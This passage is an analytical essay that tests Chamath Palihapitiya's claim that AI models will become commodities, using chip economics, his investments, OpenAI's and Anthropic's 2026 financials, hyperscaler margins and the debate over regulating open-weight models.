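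Reddit has also sued Anthropic, alleging that it took posts without permission. Data on a public website is proprietary only to the extent that its owner can stop others from copying it. A bank's internal records are much easier to guard. In his July 2026 newsletter, *Meta Moves to Sell Its Excess AI Compute*, Palihapitiya described companies that sell this kind of protection. Palantir and Nvidia had agreed to run AI inside government networks cut off from the internet. Microsoft had put $2.5 billion and 6,000 engineers into a business that builds AI for customers and promises never to use their data to train models that would commoditize those customers. A business with records worth guarding may therefore profit from them without licensing them to anyone.

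### Inference and silicon

A trained model is a file, and files are easy to copy. Arora told the June conference that the parameters of a frontier model would fit on a USB stick, and that a rival could distil a new model (train another to imitate its answers) in about 24 hours. Friar put the full cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at about $50 billion and the revenue from it at about $10 billion a year. If many companies can obtain a good model but few can afford the machines, the owners of the machines have the scarcer asset.

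Speed is scarce because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second, the chip can read the whole model 50 times a second, so it can write at most about 50 tokens a second for one user. Operators can serve many users with each reading, which makes tokens cheaper but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner. To speed up a single answer, they need faster memory, more chips working together or a smaller model. The delay matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps one after another.

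Andrew Feldman, a founder of the chipmaker Cerebras, made this argument at the conference. He said the hard part of AI was moving data from memory to the processor. Cerebras builds chips the size of a silicon wafer, with fast memory beside the processors. Feldman claimed they were 10 to 20 times better than a GPU, the kind of chip Nvidia sells. The bottleneck he described is real, though he was promoting his own product.

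Services that run models are a weaker candidate than chips. Palihapitiya wrote in July that Together AI, which rents out GPUs with software for running open-weight models, had passed $1.15 billion in annual bookings. The company says it cuts the cost of serving a model by up to 80% compared with closed systems, but part of that saving may come from using different models rather than from its software. Any other host can offer the same models, so Together AI's product is much closer to a commodity than Anthropic's.

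Palihapitiya wrote in the June notes that the cloud provider with the lowest operating costs would win, and that data centres were so inefficient that everything, including power management and storage, needed a redesign. Having the lowest costs is a sound strategy in a commodity market, but it lets only one or two efficient hosts prosper, not the whole hosting layer.

Chips could become commodities in the same way as models. A customer who buys tokens usually doesn't know or care which chip produced them, and according to Friar, OpenAI already uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, as well as chips developed with Broadcom. Nvidia's main defence is CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. If better tools let developers move a model to another maker's chips with little work, Nvidia would face the price pressure that Palihapitiya predicts for the labs.

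He can reply that a rival chip takes years to design and manufacture, while a rival model may take months. Arora said that hardware was on back order worldwide and that the bottleneck was production, not design. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that companies were asking to buy computing power from Meta for more than Meta had paid.

The advantage from a shortage is temporary, though. Makers of memory chips, which are largely interchangeable, earn a great deal when supply is short and can lose money when it is plentiful. By July 2026, SpaceX had begun selling its spare computing capacity and Meta was planning to do the same, which adds to supply. Palihapitiya's case for silicon is strongest where it rests on the difficulty of making the chips, because competitors will take longer to overcome that than to build more data centres.

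### His investments

Palihapitiya has invested in the layers he favours. Social Capital put about $10 million into Groq, a maker of inference chips, soon after former Google engineers founded it in 2016. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Such a large payment by the market leader for faster inference supports his view that the technology was scarce.

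He has also written about Groq for his subscribers. Social Capital's *AI and compute*, an index of his research, lists a conversation with Ross from 5 February 2024 and an essay on Groq from March 2025. The conversation took place four days before the All-In episode on AI investing in which he seems to have said that foundation models would have no economic value.

He has a more direct stake in applications. He co-founded 8090, which pays less for model access when labs compete on price. 8090 also sells a harness, the first one he named in his August post.

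These interests closely match his forecast, which gives him a reason to promote it. He may equally have acquired them because of the forecast, since an investor who expects chips to be scarce will invest in a chipmaker, and Social Capital backed Groq years before ChatGPT existed. The overlap is a reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

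## How he applied the claim to OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies

Palihapitiya used the claim to forecast profits for OpenAI in autumn 2024 and for Anthropic in August 2026. Both labs have since grown very fast. Anthropic has also had a profitable quarter, while OpenAI still spends about twice what it takes in.

### OpenAI at $150 billion

In autumn 2024 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $150 billion, and Palihapitiya argued against paying that much. He expected strong competition from the companies that run the big search engines and social networks, and he thought labs were running short of new data to train on.

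Competition would limit what OpenAI could charge. Google and Meta have billions of users and large advertising profits, so they can afford to offer a free assistant for years. The data shortage would limit how far OpenAI could pull ahead. Once every lab has trained on most of the useful public text, further improvement has to come from data that a lab buys or generates, and richer rivals can do both. A company that can't charge more than its rivals or stay ahead of them will struggle to earn enough to justify its valuation. At 25 times annual profit, a company valued at $150 billion needs to make a profit of $6 billion a year. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI was taking in about $300 million a month and expected to lose about $5 billion that year.

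In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, 5.7 times the one Palihapitiya had objected to (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its revenue grew even faster, to about 11 times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion in August. The $150 billion valuation was about 42 times annualized revenue, while the March 2026 valuation was about 21 times the August figure.

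In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). An investor who avoided OpenAI for Palihapitiya's reasons missed a large gain on paper, but Palihapitiya's doubt about whether the company can earn a profit remains.

His point about competition was half right. In All-In's *Anthropic's Generational Run, OpenAI Panics, AI Moats, Meta Loses Lawsuits* (2026), recorded in March, Calacanis said that OpenAI's share of the consumer market had dropped from 85% in 2024 to 75% in 2025. Palihapitiya interrupted to ask how much the market had grown. Market growth is also the best answer to his own 2024 argument, because OpenAI's sales can keep rising in a fast-growing market even as rivals take share. The data shortage did not stop models from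 improving, because labs found other ways to train them, such as reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Fable and the payback argument

In the same March episode, Palihapitiya called both labs "incredible businesses". He said that at 8090 "it's all anthropic all the time", and he rated the work of Anthropic's technical team "head and shoulders above anything else". He complained about the price and how fast 8090 was using tokens, but called these tactical issues.

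Fifteen months earlier, he had wanted 8090 to use 30 or 40 suppliers. If a company that was set up to switch suppliers still came to rely on an expensive one, the models were not interchangeable for its work, at least in March 2026. By his own account, though, 8090 mostly buys models for business software, where Anthropic is strongest.

In August, he warned about Anthropic on X, writing that the latest models were also the most expensive and that he could see "a long J curve building" if customers would not pay for them. A J curve is a graph of cumulative profit that falls while a company is spending and rises only later. According to 24/7 Wall St., he was responding to a chart posted by the analyst Kyle Chan, who said Anthropic's top model, Fable, accounted for only 11% of its revenue.

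The 11% is Fable's share of what companies in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's products, not its share of Anthropic's revenue. The data cover spending by more than 70,000 American companies, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*. They leave out consumers and companies abroad, and Ramp's customers may differ from Anthropic's other customers.

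Fable had also had little time to sell, having been back on sale for less than eight weeks when the Financial Times story appeared on 23 August. Zhao (赵) reports in *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, a Chinese summary of the story, that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in early June, that the US government soon made it withdraw the model on national security grounds, and that sales resumed on 1 July. Ramp's chief economist also said that government rules on data retention had discouraged customers.

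Still, the analysts and investors in Zhao's account mainly blamed Fable's price and said older models were good enough for most work. Miles Clements, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, said most people did not need to work at the frontier, even though Accel has nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, which gives him a strong incentive to promote its best model.

That supports Palihapitiya's view of Fable, but Anthropic also released a cheaper model, Opus 5, on 24 July, and it overtook Fable in Ramp's data within a month. Xu (许) reports in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* that an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said, in a discussion with colleagues, that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Customers were paying for new models, though not for the most expensive one. A lab can also use a large model to help train smaller ones. If Anthropic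 does this with Fable, some of the return on Fable will come from sales of cheaper models.

### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing. On 2 November it added its third-quarter results, which are covered in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026). *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) noted that some people had been talking of $2 trillion a few weeks before.

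| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $852 billion (March 2026) | About $1.5 trillion (November 2026) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.6 billion |

The two revenue figures are not directly comparable. Palihapitiya had warned of this in March, when he said that OpenAI recognized revenue conservatively while Anthropic counted "gross tonnage". *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirmed from the prospectus that Anthropic records cloud marketplace sales gross, meaning it counts the full amount customers pay. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue, while a company using the net method would record $80.

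Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, so the two labs had about the same revenue when it was counted the same way.

Anthropic reportedly had $4.8 billion in cost of revenue on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, a gross margin of about 85%. That figure appears in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used data on computing to estimate a margin of 44% for the second quarter. One analyst adjusted the reported figures and got about 65%, which on the same revenue would mean counting another $6.8 billion as a direct cost.

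Accounting choices can produce a gap of that size. Suppose inference for the $100 sale costs $15. The gross margin is 85% if Anthropic treats the cloud company's $20 as a marketing expense, and 65% if it treats the $20 as a cost of revenue.

By either figure, the commodity claim's prediction that labs would earn thin margins on inference was wrong about Anthropic as of autumn 2026. Levie's version of the claim, with tokens priced 10 or 20% above the cost of computing, implies a gross margin of 9 to 17%. A gross margin of 85% means Anthropic's revenue is nearly seven times its direct costs, and 65% means it is almost three times.

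The accounts show a small effect from price pressure. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. According to the SemiAnalysis discussion, Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing capacity rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. Better chips and software let each machine produce more tokens, so revenue per machine can rise while the price per token falls.

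### What a high gross margin leaves out

Gross margin leaves out the cost of training, which worried Palihapitiya in August. In an invented example, a model that costs $6 billion to train and earns $1.2 billion a month after running costs would need five months to recover its training cost. If rivals caught up after four months, it would have earned $4.8 billion and still be $1.2 billion short.

What happens next depends on how well the model sells once it has lost its lead:

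| Monthly earnings after the lead ends | Total time to pay back |
|---|---|
| $1.2 billion (unchanged) | 5 months |
| $600 million (half) | 6 months |
| $120 million (a tenth) | 14 months |

The model could earn a gross margin of 85% throughout those first four months, with revenue of about $1.4 billion a month and inference costs of about $200 million a month, and still not have paid for itself. Four months is a realistic lead, at the upper end of the gap between open-weight models and the frontier in the summer of 2026.

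Anthropic's models keep selling after better ones arrive. In the Ramp figures for July that Willison lists, the models numbered 4.5 and 4.6 drew 18.2% of spending on Anthropic, more than twice Fable's 8.0%. If 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, older ones brought in about $3.4 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for the whole company in the same quarter of 2025. An old model therefore earns more in a growing market than it would in a steady one. But most of the money still comes from models less than six months old, so a lab that falls behind for two quarters would be in trouble.

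Operating profit is a better test than gross margin because it also subtracts the costs of research and training. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing bought at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of that computing at $5 billion. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. So Anthropic was roughly covering its current training costs out of current sales, which is evidence against the claim that models have no economic value.

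Anthropic's much larger net losses are a poor measure of its business. The third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. When the shares become more valuable, the notes do too, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains an earlier $80 billion loss the same way and says cash flow was a positive $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

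Palihapitiya's worry applies more to the years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can cancel some contracts, including those with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, but its long-term contracts fix its costs while competition could force it to lower its prices. PitchBook calculated that even the May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40 to 50%. To reach that range from $68 billion, revenue would have to grow roughly 50 to 60% a year for four years. A margin of 85% would lower the revenue needed, but the listing price, at one and a half times the May valuation, would raise it.

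OpenAI is in a weaker position, and the commodity claim may describe a lab in second place better than the leader. The SemiAnalysis analysts thought OpenAI might have to compete on price for a long time unless its product became the best again. It had already cut prices sharply in July. Some of the analysts, though, pointed to its sales force and long contracts as protection.

### The cloud companies

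Palihapitiya has changed his emphasis on the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google). In an early forecast, he named their cloud businesses among the winners, along with new companies building clouds for AI. He expected them to make money while models and specialized hardware became commodities.

In June 2026 he said instead that the hyperscalers held the "thinnest parts of the margin stack", meaning they kept the least profit from each dollar of sales. The same month he described a way they could do better. Malik (2026) reports in a Stocktwits article that Palihapitiya argued the labs' leaders had frightened the public, and that hyperscalers could use this fear to persuade governments to control access to AI. Providers would then have to verify customers' identities, monitor their activity and keep audit trails. Few small providers could afford this,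 so the hyperscalers would become gatekeepers. Palihapitiya presented this as a danger because it would turn an open technology into an oligopoly.

In July he listed hyperscalers among the companies that would keep their value if model prices collapsed. They could do so even with thin margins if they sold enough. A company that keeps 10% of $300 billion in sales earns $30 billion, more than the $20 billion earned by one that keeps 50% of $40 billion. Cheaper models would lead people to run more of them, which would increase demand for the machines hyperscalers rent out. The gatekeeper argument adds a separate source of profit, since rules that drive out small competitors would let the survivors raise prices.

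It is doubtful that the margins are thin. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on $33 billion of revenue, a margin of about 35%. That figure includes older services such as storage, and renting out AI chips may be less profitable. But Anthropic's experience a year later suggests that sellers of computing were still in the stronger bargaining position. Anthropic said in its prospectus that computing under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, yet it bought $5 billion of short-term computing in one quarter.

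A bigger weakness in his July view is that the labs are among the hyperscalers' largest customers. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. If model prices collapsed, the labs might be unable to pay for the computing capacity they have ordered, and the stakes would lose value. The hyperscalers would still do well only if other customers, such as companies running open-weight models, rented that capacity at a similar price. They would need those customers quickly, because chips lose value as better ones come out.

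### Should governments protect the labs?

In posts in July 2026, Palihapitiya concluded that the government should not shield frontier labs from open-weight competition. If a free model does most jobs nearly as well as an expensive one, restricting the free model makes every business that uses AI pay more, and much of the extra money goes to the labs' shareholders. David Sacks had made a related argument in the March episode, saying that Anthropic wanted companies to need the federal government's permission to release new models, and that this would create barriers new entrants could not overcome, whatever Anthropic's motives.

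This is a sound argument against protecting the labs' profits, and it would hold even if models weren't commodities, because buyers gain from competition in most markets. But the main case for restricting open-weight models is about misuse and safety, and low prices don't reduce those risks. A lab can watch for customers who use a closed model to plan cyberattacks, and cut them off. But once it has published a model's parameters, it cannot take them back, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A low price makes such a model more useful to everyone, including attackers.

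Both supporters and opponents of restrictions can cite the small gap between open and closed models. If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability a few months after closed ones, controls on the closed models delay its spread by only a few months, and Palihapitiya could say that the controls' drawbacks outweigh the benefit of that delay. Supporters could reply that the rules must therefore cover open-weight models too, and that a few months may be long enough to fix the software an attacker would target.

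Security rules do not always favour the labs. The government's action in June 2026 took Anthropic's best model off the market, and Zhao reports that it clearly slowed the company's revenue growth that month. A rule that applies to any model with a given dangerous ability, open or closed, can be justified on safety grounds even if it raises prices. A rule that restricts open-weight models but not equally capable closed ones is justified only if there is evidence that openness itself adds to the danger. Without that evidence, Palihapitiya's suspicion of protectionism is reasonable.
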